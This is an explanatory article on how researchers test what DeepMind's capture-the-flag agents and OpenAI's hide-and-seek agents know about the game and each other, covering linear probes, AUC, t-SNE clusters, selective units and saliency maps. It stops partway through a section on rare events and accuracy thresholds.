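# What Capture-the-Flag and Hide-and-Seek Agents Know About the Game and About Each Other

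## The two games, their agents and the ways of testing what an agent knows

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared world. Each program, or agent, is a neural network that receives observations from a game and chooses actions. Training adjusts the network so that its actions earn more reward. In 2018 the AI laboratory DeepMind presented agents that had learned to play capture the flag this way, and OpenAI did the same for hide-and-seek in 2019.

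The agents in both games became skilled. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports that its Capture-the-Flag agents won more often than people with experience of first-person video games. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes and seekers learned to climb in over ramps, although nobody had programmed these tactics. But skilled play doesn't show how much an agent knows. An agent that defends its base well may be keeping track of where each opponent is, or it may just have a habit of returning to base that happens to win games. To tell which, researchers have to test what an agent knows separately from how well it plays.

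### Capture the flag and the FTW agent

DeepMind's game runs in a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person video game from 1999. Each of the two teams has a base with a flag in it. A team scores a capture when one of its players touches the other team's flag, carries it home and touches the team's own flag. The team's own flag must be at its base at that moment, so a team has to defend as well as attack. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

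Players can tag opponents. A tagged player reappears at its own base after a delay, and any flag it was carrying drops and becomes stray. A stray flag stays where it fell until a player touches it. A player from the team that owns the flag returns it to base immediately by touching it, while a player from the other team picks it up and can continue the run.

In training, teams of two agents played each other on a map that changed with every game. For indoor games, a program generated new mazes of rooms and corridors. Outdoor maps came from a stock of 1,000 hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's account for general readers, explains that the changing layout forces agents to acquire general strategies, since a memorised map is of no use in the next match. Teammates have no channel for talking to each other. Each player's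 screen shows its team, its shield and the status of the flags, so an agent can read some facts about the flags directly instead of inferring them from events.

DeepMind called its agent the FTW agent, for "For The Win". It receives a colour image of 84 × 84 pixels 15 times a second and responds to each by choosing one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging, which makes 4,500 decisions in a five-minute game. A convolutional network, a standard design for processing pictures, processes the image and passes the result to two recurrent cores. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from one moment to the next as working memory. The fast core updates its hidden state at every step, and the slow core does so once every five to twenty steps, or roughly once a second. The slow core produces an expectation for the stretch of play ahead, and the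 fast core revises it as new images arrive. Training rewards the agent for scoring well and penalises it more the further the fast core's output departs from the slow core's expectation. The agent also has a separate memory store that it can write to and read from later in the game.

Agents rewarded only for winning or losing at the end of a five-minute game learned nothing, because the signal was too rare. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore let each agent develop its own reward from 13 kinds of game event, such as picking up the flag, being tagged or the opponents scoring. Several of these events concern the teammate, for example "teammate picked up the flag", and the network receives its latest reward as an input. The network can therefore get information about a teammate who is not on the screen.

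Thirty such agents trained in parallel for about 450,000 games. A matchmaking rule picked each game's players from this population, favouring players of similar skill. An agent that fell too far behind another copied the better agent's network and reward settings, then made small random changes to the settings. Every agent therefore played with and against a range of agents that played differently from it.

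### Hide-and-seek and its agent

OpenAI's game takes place in a physics simulator, on a square floor with randomly placed walls and rooms. One to three hiders face one to three seekers. The floor also has three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Any agent can drag objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents can build a fort from locked boxes, or push a ramp against a wall to jump over it.

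A round lasts 240 steps. The first 40%, or 96 steps, are a preparation phase in which the seekers cannot move and no agent earns a reward. After that, each team is rewarded as a whole, based on line of sight. At each step, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents that stray too far outside the play area receive a penalty of 10. Moving a box earns no reward, as OpenAI stressed in its post on the experiment, so any use of boxes and ramps has to come from the incentive to hide or find.

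Perception is much easier for the hide-and-seek agent than for the FTW agent, because the simulator gives it the positions and velocities of objects and other agents as numbers instead of an image. It also receives the size of the boxes, each agent's team and the preparation time left. A mask removes any object or agent that is hidden by a wall or box or lies outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. Thirty evenly spaced range sensors measure distances all around the agent. The network combines these inputs and passes the result to a single recurrent layer of 256 units, whose hidden state is the agent's only memory of what it no longer sees.

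Training used a second network, the value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so helps judge whether an action was better than usual. It received the whole state of the game, including everything behind walls. It isn't used after training, so a hider can't use it to find a hidden seeker. But it helped a great deal during training. When Baker and colleagues masked the value function in the same way as the agent's own view, agents trained with the same computing budget never got beyond the stage at which seekers use ramps.

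In the main hide-and-seek experiments, all hiders and seekers ran copies of one network, each with its own observations and hidden state. An agent's opponents in training therefore acted as it would have acted in their place, which was not true in DeepMind's population of thirty agents.

### Probes, selective units and transfer tasks

To test what an agent knows, researchers need to know the right answer themselves, which is often hard with animals or people. In a computer game, the engine, the program that runs the game world, holds the exact state at every instant, including where each player stands, who has the flag, and which walls block which line of sight. Researchers can save that state next to the agent's internal activations and obtain millions of correctly labelled moments with little effort. They can also label each moment with what happens later in the recording. The approach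 is common in research on game-playing agents. *CORA* (2026), a study of memory in such agents, cites earlier work by Anand and colleagues, who took their labels directly from bytes in a game's working memory. Because such labels record only what is true in the game, a test based on them would give much the same result for an agent with a firm but mistaken expectation about a hidden opponent as for an agent with no expectation at all.

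The commonest test is the linear probe. A researcher picks a yes-or-no question, such as "Is my teammate carrying the flag?", and collects many hidden states with the engine's answer to each. A simple classifier then learns one weight for every unit in the hidden state. Its score for a new moment is

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where the h's are the activations of the units, the w's are the learned weights and b is a constant. A high score means "yes". The researcher checks the classifier on games that it did not learn from, and if it does well there, the fact is decodable from the hidden state. The agent itself does not change in the process: as *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) points out, the probe has no effect on the training of the network under study.

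The probe is kept simple because a more powerful classifier could work out the answer itself from other information in the hidden state, and its success would then reveal more about the classifier than about the agent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which probes language models for what they infer about an opponent, restricts its main probes to linear ones for this reason. The restriction makes failures harder to interpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to find it. They add that a probe's success does not establish that the agent uses the information.

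Even a very good probe score may not be the result of learning. A visible flag is already in the pixels, and a network with random weights will pass on much of that information. Researchers therefore repeat the probe on an untrained baseline, the same network before any training. *CoLA* (2026), a study of two robot arms that coordinate through learned messages, reports one clear case where learning explained the score and one where it didn't. In the first task, a probe identified a marker's colour from a robot's messages in 73% of trials, compared with 33%, or chance, when the messages came from a model whose message channel the researchers had cut during training. In the second, a probe recovered the position of a held object almost perfectly, but it also did so from an untrained network. The arm gripped the object rigidly, so the object's position could already be worked out from the arm's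 joint readings.

Results of probes usually come as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". Google's *Classification*, a lesson in the company's machine-learning course, defines it as the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. Suppose that a probe for "Is my teammate carrying the flag?" has scored five moments of a game (the numbers are invented):

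| Moment | True answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | no | 0.7 |
| C | yes | 0.6 |
| D | no | 0.4 |
| E | no | 0.2 |

Calculating the AUC means comparing the probe's score for every "yes" moment with its score for every "no" moment. A teaching note from the Albert Einstein College of Medicine uses the same method for patients with and without heart disease. Here, two "yes" moments and three "no" moments make six pairs. A scores higher than B, D and E, while C scores higher than D and E but lower than B. The probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 83%.

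Plain accuracy would depend on the cutoff between "yes" and "no". With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe gets four of the five moments right. If all its scores were halved, it would answer "no" every time and get only three right, although the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when the event is rare. If a flag is stray in 5 moments out of 100, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time, yet its AUC is 50% because it gives every moment the same score. AUC also has a weakness with rare events, and Google recommends it for comparing models mainly when "yes" and "no" cases are roughly balanced.

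A probe may use a weighted sum of hundreds of units, whereas researchers searching for selective units look for a single unit whose activation is almost enough to tell whether some game fact holds. They check the units one at a time for a cut-off value that separates activations meaning "yes" from those meaning "no". Many facts that a probe can decode fail this test because the network has spread them over many units. A failure is therefore evidence about how the network stores a fact, not about whether it stores the fact at all.

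OpenAI relied mainly on transfer tasks, which test how an agent behaves on a new task after it has trained on something else. Researchers usually fine-tune the agent, meaning they train it further on the new task, and compare its progress with that of a network that starts from scratch. If the experienced agent learns faster or ends up better, something from its earlier training has carried over. Baker and colleagues wrote five such tasks, ranging from counting boxes that have vanished behind a wall to building a shelter. They used transfer because reward is a poor measure of learning in a competitive game. When hiders and seekers improve at the same pace, the reward can look the same as if neither side were learning. Ratings like those used in chess do track improvement, but researchers cannot tell from them whether it comes from a new skill or from getting better at an old one.

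### Four things an agent might know about another

Most of the questions these tests can answer are about the game in general, such as where the agent is or whether its flag is at its base. Fewer are about the other players, and some of those are much harder for an agent than others. The questions about other players in the experiments on both games, and in later work, can be sorted into four kinds, from easiest to hardest.

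1. *A visible fact about the other agent.* The teammate is in view, or the opponent ahead is carrying a flag. The FTW agent has to extract such a fact from pixels, which is an achievement of perception. The hide-and-seek agent receives the positions of visible players as numbers, so a probe that finds them in its hidden state shows little more than that the network has passed on its input.

2. *The other agent's position when it is out of sight.* This takes memory at the least. During the preparation phase of hide-and-seek, memory is enough, since the seekers cannot move and remain where the hider last saw them. Once they are free, the hider also has to anticipate where they will go. The rules of capture the flag sometimes supply the answer: an agent that has just tagged an opponent could place that opponent at the enemy base without seeing it there.

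3. *What the other agent can see.* The answer depends on where the other agent stands, which way it faces and what lies between it and the thing in question. Hiders earn their reward for exactly this, for being where no seeker sees them. But lines of sight run in both directions. When a hider has a clear view of a seeker, the seeker usually has a clear view of the hider, and a network that registered only "I see a seeker" would answer most questions about the seeker's view correctly. A convincing test needs moments at which the two come apart, as when a seeker comes up behind a hider's back.

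4. *The other agent's goals or abilities.* Here the game engine is of little help, because no variable in it records what a trained network is aiming at or how good it is. The two games also offer little to find out. Team membership fixes the broad goal, and the hide-and-seek agent receives each player's team as an input. Skill did vary among DeepMind's thirty agents, though the matchmaking rule kept the differences within any one game small. Researchers who want to test for this kind of knowledge have to create the differences themselves, by giving an agent partners or opponents whose aims or skills they have set in advance, and then probe for the setting. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* takes up the same kind of question with language models in repeated games, where the probes look for the opponent's type and its strategy. Neither is visible in any single move, so a model has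 to infer them from how the opponent has played over many rounds.

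## DeepMind's linear probes of the capture-the-flag agent

Jaderberg and colleagues say that DeepMind's capture-the-flag agent "knows" a fact about the game if logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe, can accurately predict that fact from the agent's hidden state. The hidden state here is the numbers in both of the agent's recurrent cores.

This definition excludes some things that most people would call knowledge, such as a fact that the network stores and the agent acts on all the time, but that no weighted sum of units recovers. It also includes facts that most people wouldn't say the agent knows, because they can be decoded but have no influence on what it does. Only an intervention can show whether a decodable fact has any influence. The supplementary material requires "sufficient accuracy" without giving a figure, so knowledge in this sense comes in degrees, and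 a score is most informative when compared with another network's score on the same question.

### Forty questions at five points in time

The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game and posed each one at five points in time, from the distant past to the future, which makes 200 features. One question asks whether the agent has the flag at the moment. Another, "Did I see my teammate recently?", concerns the past, and a third, "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", concerns the future. The tense depends on the moment from which the label comes. For a question about the present, the researchers pair a hidden state with the engine's answer at the same instant. For the past or the future, they pair it with the engine's answer a fixed number of frames earlier or later. If k is that number of frames, the probe estimates

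P(the answer at time t + k is "yes") = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

where s is the linear probe's score for the activations at time t. The formula turns this score into a probability between 0 and 1. Each of the 200 features gets its own set of weights.

The data consisted of 4.5 million game situations. A five-minute game has 4,500 agent steps, so this is equivalent to 1,000 complete games. The data contain far fewer than 4.5 million independent examples, because situations a fifteenth of a second apart are almost the same.

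Jaderberg and colleagues used balanced logistic regression, in which the "yes" cases and the "no" cases carry equal weight in total, however rare one of them is. A common way to do this is to choose the weights that minimise

loss = −(1/N_yes) Σ_yes log p − (1/N_no) Σ_no log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the probe gives to "yes", and N_yes and N_no are the numbers of cases of each kind. Without the balancing, a probe for a rare event could reach a low loss by giving "yes" a small probability everywhere.

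They then tested each probe by three-fold cross-validation, dividing the games into three parts, training the probe on two, testing it on the third, and repeating this until each part had served once as the test. They kept all the moments from a game in the same part. If they had split the data by moment instead, the test would have included near-copies of the training examples, and the probe could have scored well by relying on features specific to one game. Splitting by game means that a probe must rely on a pattern that also holds in other games, which usually take place on other maps.

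The researchers repeated this analysis on the FTW agent at different points in its training, on an untrained FTW agent with random weights, and on a simpler agent trained by self-play, in which copies of one network filled all four positions in every training game. The self-play agent had a single recurrent core and learned from the fixed point values that Quake III Arena assigns to game events, whereas the FTW agents developed their own rewards.

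### How long "recently" and "soon" are

The probes covered a shorter stretch of play than words such as "recently" and "soon" suggest. The five offsets run from 20 frames before the hidden state to 20 frames after it. A frame could mean a game update or an agent step. The agent acts 15 times a second and the game repeats each action four times, so the game updates 60 times a second. Twenty frames therefore last a third of a second if they are game updates, or 1.33 seconds if they are agent steps.

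The unit is more likely to be agent steps, because the researchers count recorded play in agent steps elsewhere in the study, describing two seconds as 30 steps. Even with this unit, the "distant past" is at most about 1.3 seconds back in a 300-second game.

Little changes in the game in 1.33 seconds. If a flag stayed in the same condition for 20 seconds on average, for example (an invented figure), its condition would change in only about one in fifteen windows of that length. A probe that reads the flag's present condition well will therefore also do well on the same question about the recent past or near future, even if the agent has no memory or foresight. To isolate memory, researchers would have to score the probe only on moments when the answer had just changed, and to isolate foresight, only on moments when it was about to change.

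An agent's current position and speed can be enough to answer a question about the future such as "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" For example, an agent running through the doorway of the base will be inside a second later. The same holds for questions about other players. A visible teammate mostly continues what it was doing over the next 1.3 seconds, so a good score would not show that the agent knew anything about the teammate's plans.

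The FTW agent's training gave it reason to look further ahead than this. It learned to maximise a sum of future rewards, with each reward reduced by 1% for every step of delay. A reward 100 steps away, or 6.7 seconds, still counts for 37% of an immediate one. An agent that could anticipate an opponent's position six seconds ahead would have benefited, and probes with longer offsets could have been used to test for this ability.

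Jaderberg and colleagues found that the FTW agent's hidden state encodes the past particularly well. Some of its advantage over the self-play agent on questions about the past may come from the network's design rather than from anything it learned to remember. The FTW agent's slow core keeps the same state between updates, so shortly before an update, part of the hidden state is a summary of the situation up to 20 steps ago, about as far back as the probes went. The self-play agent has only one core, which changes at every step.

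*Science* published the study in 2019, a year after the preprint. In the accompanying post, Jaderberg and colleagues point to two additions: agents that play the full game of Quake III Arena, and agents that receive every image 267 milliseconds late, to match human reaction times. Neither addition changes the probe study. The delayed agents would have been interesting to probe, though, because they see everything four steps late, so even a question about the present concerns something they have not yet seen.

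### What became decodable, and in what order

In the preprint's text, Jaderberg and colleagues report one pair of scores, for the state in which both flags are stray. The AUC is 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for the self-play agent. They present this as an example of how well the FTW agent encodes the past, so the probes were probably tested on whether both flags had been stray a moment earlier.

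AUC measures how well the probe ranks "yes" cases above "no" cases, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that the probe is right 91% of the time. Suppose that both flags are stray in 1% of moments, and that the probe's scores for "yes" and "no" cases form two bell curves of equal width. At an AUC of 91%, a cutoff halfway between the peaks would correctly label about 83% of the "yes" cases and mislabel about 17% of the "no" cases. Among 10,000 moments, the probe would label about 83 of the 100 true cases and 1,680 of the 9,900 others as "yes", so fewer than one in twenty of its "yes" labels would be correct.

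The state "both flags are stray" also combines two facts, "our flag is stray" and "their flag is stray", and a linear probe can do the combining itself. Suppose one direction in the hidden state is 1 when the team's own flag is stray and 0 otherwise, and a second direction does the same for the opponents' flag. Their sum is 2 when both flags are stray and at most 1 in every other case, so a probe that adds them ranks the cases perfectly even if the network has never combined the two facts. A high score is therefore good evidence that the hidden state encodes whether each flag is stray, but weaker evidence that the agent represents the combined situation, in which neither team can score until somebody recovers a flag.

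The 21-point gap between the two agents can't be attributed to a single cause either, because they differ in recurrent core, memory store, training partners and rewards. For their tournaments, Jaderberg and colleagues had also trained agents that differed from the FTW agent in fewer ways, including one that lacked only the two timescales. Probe scores for these agents could have narrowed down the cause, but the comparison doesn't include them.

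As the FTW agent trained, facts about its own base became decodable first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and about picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and about the teammate's situation became decodable later than the immediately useful facts about the flag.

On indoor maps, the agent cannot recognise its own base from wall colour alone. The red team's base has red walls and the blue team's has blue walls, but training games assigned agents to the two teams at random, so red walls mark the agent's own base in some games and its opponents' base in others. A weighted sum of wall colour and team colour cannot separate these cases either. Let each colour be 1 for red and 0 for blue, with weights a and b. The sum would have to be higher when the colours match, where it is a + b or 0, than when they differ, where it is a or b. But the two matching sums add up to a + b, and so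 do the two mismatched sums, so the matching sums cannot both be higher. If the probe succeeds both when the agent is on the red team and when it is on the blue team, the network has either combined the two colours itself or used another cue, such as having just reappeared in that room.

Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that the rest of the order in which facts became decodable depended on how useful each fact was, and the agent's changing rewards fit this. Early in training, the agent's reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled. Facts about picking up the flag became decodable while picking it up earned the most reward, and facts about tagging became decodable later.

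Exposure alone would produce much the same order. Every agent starts in its own base and reappears there whenever an opponent tags it, so even an agent that moves at random sees a lot of that room. It reaches the opponents' base only after it has learned to find its way through a maze. Large coloured walls are also easier to detect in an image of 84 × 84 pixels than a small moving player. Facts about the teammate might have become decodable late because they were of little use at first, or because they were harder to see. They were late only relative to the other facts, since probes could decode whether the teammate held the flag after about 45,000 games, a tenth of the way through training.

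Jaderberg and colleagues also averaged the scores for all 200 features at each stage and plotted the result as a percentage of game knowledge. This percentage is useful for following one agent through training, but its absolute value depends on the list of questions. A list with more questions about rooms and fewer about teammates would give a different percentage for the same network. The 200 features also amount to far fewer than 200 separate pieces of knowledge, because each question appears five times within less than three seconds of play.

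### Clusters of similar hidden states

A probe can only find what its question asks for. To see how the hidden states are organised without choosing a question in advance, Jaderberg and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that draws points with many coordinates on a flat map. For every pair of hidden states, t-SNE first computes how close they are compared with their other neighbours. If hᵢ and hⱼ are two hidden states, the closeness of j to i is proportional to

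exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where σᵢ adjusts to how crowded the region around hᵢ is. The method then places a dot on the map for each hidden state and moves the dots until closeness on the map matches closeness in the network as well as possible. It takes much more care to keep neighbours together than to keep distant points at the right distance. A tight group of dots is therefore meaningful, while the size of a group and the gap between two groups mean little.

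The researchers coloured each dot by what was happening in the game at that moment. t-SNE had no access to this information, yet dots of the same colour formed clusters. The clusters corresponded to combinations of the flags' status, whether the agent was waiting to reappear after an opponent had tagged it, and the type of room it was in. The 2019 post also lists the visible teammates and opponents among the facts that determined the colours. The state of the game is thus one of the main ways in which the agent's hidden states differ from each other, and this can be seen without training a classifier.

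Much of this clustering could arise without any understanding of the game. Two images from rooms with red walls resemble each other, and a network that passes on its input will have similar hidden states for both. Successive moments of the same game also lie close together, so a flag that is stray for 20 seconds produces 300 neighbouring dots of the same colour. *Graying the Black Box* (Zahavy and colleagues, 2016) applied t-SNE to agents that play Atari games and found groups that centred on what was on the screen or on what was happening over a sequence of moments. It also used facts from the game emulator, such as the positions of the player and the enemy, to filter the dots and work out what they had in common.

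The self-play agent helps separate these explanations. It received the same kind of images at the same rate, so if similar images and successive moments were enough to produce the clusters, they should have appeared in its hidden states too. Its map was much less orderly, especially in relation to who had the flags. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore have good reason to say the clusters reflect more than how the screen looks, but the comparison again doesn't show which difference between the two agents is responsible.

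They also drew "neural response maps". For each question, they took every unit's average activation when the answer was "yes" and subtracted its average activation when the answer was "no". Each map shows which units rise and fall together in a given game situation. The agent's representation of some facts, such as whether the teammate holds the opponents' flag, depended heavily on single units.

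### Three routes by which flag and teammate facts reach the agent

In the published design, the on-screen display, the previous reward and a training task in which the agent predicts rewards could all help the agent represent the facts about flags and teammates that the probes decode. These routes are easier than piecing the facts together from what it sees in the maze, which would require it, for example, to watch an opponent leave with the flag, remember this, and update its memory when the flag returns. We can only infer from the design that the three routes contributed to the probes' scores. Jaderberg and colleagues removed none of them in their experiments, so nobody knows how much each one mattered.

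An agent that has learned to read the flag status on its screen can tell that a flag is stray without having seen anyone drop it. The display may also be enough to infer some facts about the teammate. In a two-against-two game, if the agent's team has the opponents' flag and the agent isn't carrying it, the teammate must be. A network could work this out with no record of where the teammate is or what it has been doing.

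There is some evidence that the display mattered. Jaderberg and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter the agent's value function, its running estimate of future reward. The estimate was sensitive to flags, other players and parts of the on-screen information. But the display can't fully explain the high scores, because the self-play agent had the same display and reached only 70% on the question about stray flags. A network still has to learn to read the display and keep the result in its hidden state.

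*The previous reward.* The latest reward is one of the inputs to the fast core. When the teammate picks up the flag at the far end of the maze, the FTW agent gets a positive reward at that moment, even if it cannot see the teammate. The self-play agent also receives its previous reward, but Quake's points cover fewer events:

| Event | Self-play agent's reward | FTW agent's reward at the start of training |
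|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | 6 | positive |
| The agent picks up the flag | 1 | positive |
| The agent returns its team's flag | 1 | positive |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | positive |
| The agent tags an opponent without the flag | 1 | positive |
| The teammate captures the flag | 5 | positive |
| The teammate picks up the flag | 0 | positive |
| The teammate returns the team's flag | 0 | positive |
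| An opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag | 0 | negative |
| The opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | 0 | negative |

The self-play agent thus gets no signal when its teammate or an opponent picks up a flag, or when an opponent tags it and it loses the flag. The FTW agent gets a signal in all these cases. It did better on stray flags and on who has which flag, and its reward input is more informative about these facts. Part of the gap between 91% and 70% may therefore reflect better information rather than a better memory or understanding of the game.

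A reward lasts for one step, but the teammate may carry the flag for many seconds, so the network still has to keep track of the carry in its hidden state. The size of a reward doesn't always identify the event, either. No reward marks the moment when an opponent tags the teammate and the flag falls, or when the teammate tags an opposing carrier. In both cases, an agent that relied on rewards alone would go on treating the flag as taken until somebody picked it up again or returned it. A test could use these moments. If the probe's output changed when the flag fell, with the flag and both players out of sight, the agent probably got the information from the display.

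*Reward prediction.* No agent was ever given the answers to the 40 questions. Jaderberg and colleagues emphasise that the agents were "never explicitly trained to model this knowledge", and conclude that it emerged purely through reinforcement learning. But all the agents also trained on auxiliary tasks, alongside the main task of earning reward. In one of these, the network had to predict rewards from sequences of three images. Rewards are rare in ordinary play, but half of the examples came from moments with a reward. The network therefore got far more practice with the moments around a pick-up, a tag or a capture than it would have got from playing alone.

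To predict the reward for "teammate picked up the flag", a network has to detect a teammate approaching the opponents' flag, which is close to some of the facts the researchers later probed for. The self-play agent had the same auxiliary task, but it predicted Quake's points. A teammate's pick-up earned no points, so the task did not train that agent to detect one. The claim that the knowledge emerged without explicit training is therefore fair in the sense that the agent was given no labels for the probed facts, but it understates the role of a task that singled out many of the same events.

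Researchers could separate the routes without much difficulty. They could replay recorded games to the trained network with the display blanked out, or with the previous reward fixed at zero, and measure how far the probe scores fall. To measure what reward prediction contributed, they would have to train a new agent without it. If "my teammate has the flag" could still be decoded with no display and no reward input, the agent would have to be following the teammate's actions by sight.

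The answer to "Did I see my teammate recently?" depends on what was on the agent's own screen during the last second or so. A network can encode it without estimating where the teammate went afterwards. The fact that the teammate holds the flag is more informative, since it can be true of a teammate far out of sight. But it is also a fact about the state of the game, and the agent could treat it just like "the flag is stray", without representing the teammate as a player who sees things and pursues a goal.

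### What an untrained network and a control task can rule out

The comparison with an untrained FTW agent helps readers avoid crediting training for everything a probe can decode. A network with random weights still turns different images into different activations, and if it is recurrent, it also keeps a fading trace of its recent input. A probe may be able to read a good deal from that trace, especially when no question concerns anything more than 1.3 seconds in the past. In *CoLA*, a probe recovered the position of a robot's object almost perfectly from an untrained network. When a trained network scores clearly higher than an untrained one on the same question, the difference must come from training.

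For the comparison to be fair, both networks have to process the same games. An untrained agent moves at random and will hardly ever carry a flag, so if each agent were tested on its own play, the two probes would face different mixtures of situations. One probe could then score higher because its situations were easier to tell apart. Replaying the same recorded games to both networks avoids this problem. The comparison with the self-play agent needs the same precaution.

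Even a fair comparison with an untrained network doesn't show what an agent learned in training. An agent that has merely learned to pick out the few pixels of the flag display will beat the untrained network on every question about flags. So will one that has learned to infer how the flags move through the maze from what the other players do.

Another worry is that the probe learns the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this in their 2019 paper *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose a probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a word is a noun or a verb. As a control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has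 which label. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity. If a probe does almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is mainly evidence that it can memorise.

An untrained baseline changes only the network, whereas a control task keeps the network and replaces the question with a meaningless one.

A game has no vocabulary, so a control task for the FTW agent needs another set of recurring items, such as the combined states of the two flags. The opponents' flag can be at its base, carried by the agent, carried by the teammate or stray, and the team's own flag can be at its base, carried by an opponent or stray, which makes twelve combinations. A researcher could label each combination "yes" or "no" by coin toss, keep those labels for all games, and train a probe to predict them.

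Memorising is a smaller danger here than in language, because a linear probe has only one weight per unit, must fit around three million moments in each round of cross-validation, and is then tested on games it was not trained on. The control task would mainly help to interpret a high score. If the hidden state kept all twelve combinations well apart, as the t-SNE clusters suggest it might, a linear probe could read almost any grouping of them, including the random ones. A score of 91% for "both flags are stray" would then be one of many such scores, and would be little evidence that the network represents this state differently from other groupings. If the random groupings scored much lower, the network would be making some facts about the flags easier to read than others.

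## Single units that respond to flag events

Information in a network is easiest to read when a single unit encodes it. Jaderberg and colleagues searched the FTW agent's hidden state for such units and found several that responded to flag events, including one that was active when the agent's teammate held the flag. They compared this unit to the "concept cells" found in the human brain.

### How the search works

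The researchers recorded 100 games in which the agent played against Bot 3, a scripted opponent at the middle of five skill levels. Each game lasted 4,500 agent steps, so they collected 450,000 hidden states. For each fact about the game, they fitted a decision tree with a single split, which gives one answer if the activation of unit j is above a cutoff c and the other answer if it isn't.

The fitting procedure chooses j and c so that the steps above the cutoff and the steps below it are each as uniform as possible. It measures this with the Gini impurity. If a share p of the steps in a group are "yes", the group's impurity is

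G = 2p(1 − p),

which is 0 when every step has the same answer and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them are "yes". The procedure keeps the unit and cutoff with the lowest average impurity, weighting each group by its size. If the resulting rule was right in more than 97% of the 450,000 steps, Jaderberg and colleagues called the unit "distinctly selective".

They scored the rule on the same steps they used to fit it. This is a smaller problem than it would be for a linear probe, because a rule with one unit and one cutoff can memorise very little. A more important limit is that the tree returns only the best unit for each fact. Other units may carry the same fact almost as well, so a distinctly selective unit may not be the only place the agent stores it.

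### What the units follow

The FTW agent had four highly selective units and the self-play agent had two. One of the FTW agent's units was active when an opponent had taken the agent's own flag, and another when its teammate held the opponents' flag. A diagram in DeepMind's 2019 post also lists "agent is respawning", meaning the agent is waiting to reappear.

Jaderberg and colleagues describe the teammate unit as active "if and only if" the teammate was holding the flag, but the threshold doesn't guarantee that. An error rate of 3% over 100 games comes to 13,500 steps, or 15 of the 500 minutes of play.

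A unit could also pass while tracking a slightly different fact. Suppose a unit is active whenever the opponents' flag is away from its base and the agent isn't carrying it. This unit differs from a true "my teammate has the flag" unit only while the flag is stray. If the flag were stray in 2% of steps (an invented figure), the unit would match the teammate's status 98% of the time without using any information about the teammate. To find out which fact the unit tracks, researchers would have to look at its activation while the flag is stray.

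### From many units to one

The teammate unit developed late. After about 45,000 training games, a probe could already decode whether the teammate held the flag, but the information was spread over many units. No single unit distinguished the two cases until around 200,000 games. According to the ratings in DeepMind's 2019 post, the agent overtook the average human player at around 100,000 games, so it could play at that level without a dedicated unit for its teammate's status.

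Jaderberg and colleagues don't explain why the network came to concentrate the fact in one unit, but earlier work on recurrent networks suggests a possible reason. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe experiments by Bowers and colleagues on networks that model human short-term memory. Some units became completely selective for one letter or word when the network had to recall a series of words, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers and colleagues argued that storing several items in the same units blends their patterns and makes them ambiguous, and that using separate units avoids this. The FTW agent also has to keep several facts in its hidden state at once, such as who has each flag, so the same explanation may apply to it, though nobody has tested this on the agent.

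### Where in the image the opponent unit is sensitive

Jaderberg and colleagues also measured how sensitive four of the selective units were to each pixel of the current image, as they had done for the value function. They computed

sensitivity = |∂f/∂x|,

added up over the pixel's three colour values, where f is the unit's activation and x is a colour value. The resulting picture is called a saliency map.

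In one short sequence, the unit that encodes whether an opponent is holding a flag is at first sensitive to the opponent carrying it. Two steps later, the unit is sensitive to both opponents. After another two steps, when a player has tagged the carrier and the flag is back at its base, the unit is sensitive to the on-screen information instead. At 15 steps a second, the shift takes about a quarter of a second.

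The sequence suggests that the unit uses whichever part of the image currently provides the information, including the flag display. If so, its activation at least partly reflects what is on the screen rather than a record of what the opponent did. But the activation also depends on the hidden state from earlier steps, and a saliency map of the current image can't show how much. A unit close to its maximum activation can also look insensitive to something that strongly affects it, because small changes in the input then make little difference.

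There are also general reasons to be cautious about saliency maps. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, review a test in which researchers replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. With many methods, the maps stayed almost the same, and they often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. They also warn that researchers who judge such maps by eye may pick examples that fit their expectations. Morcos also worked on the capture-the-flag study, which illustrates the shift with a single situation and reports no comparison with random weights. It would be more convincing to measure, over hundreds of tagged flag carriers, what share of the unit's sensitivity falls on the display before and after the tag.

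### How rare events can pass the 97% threshold

The threshold is based on accuracy, which can be misleadingly high for rare events. If a fact is true in 2% of the 450,000 steps, a rule that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time and passes.

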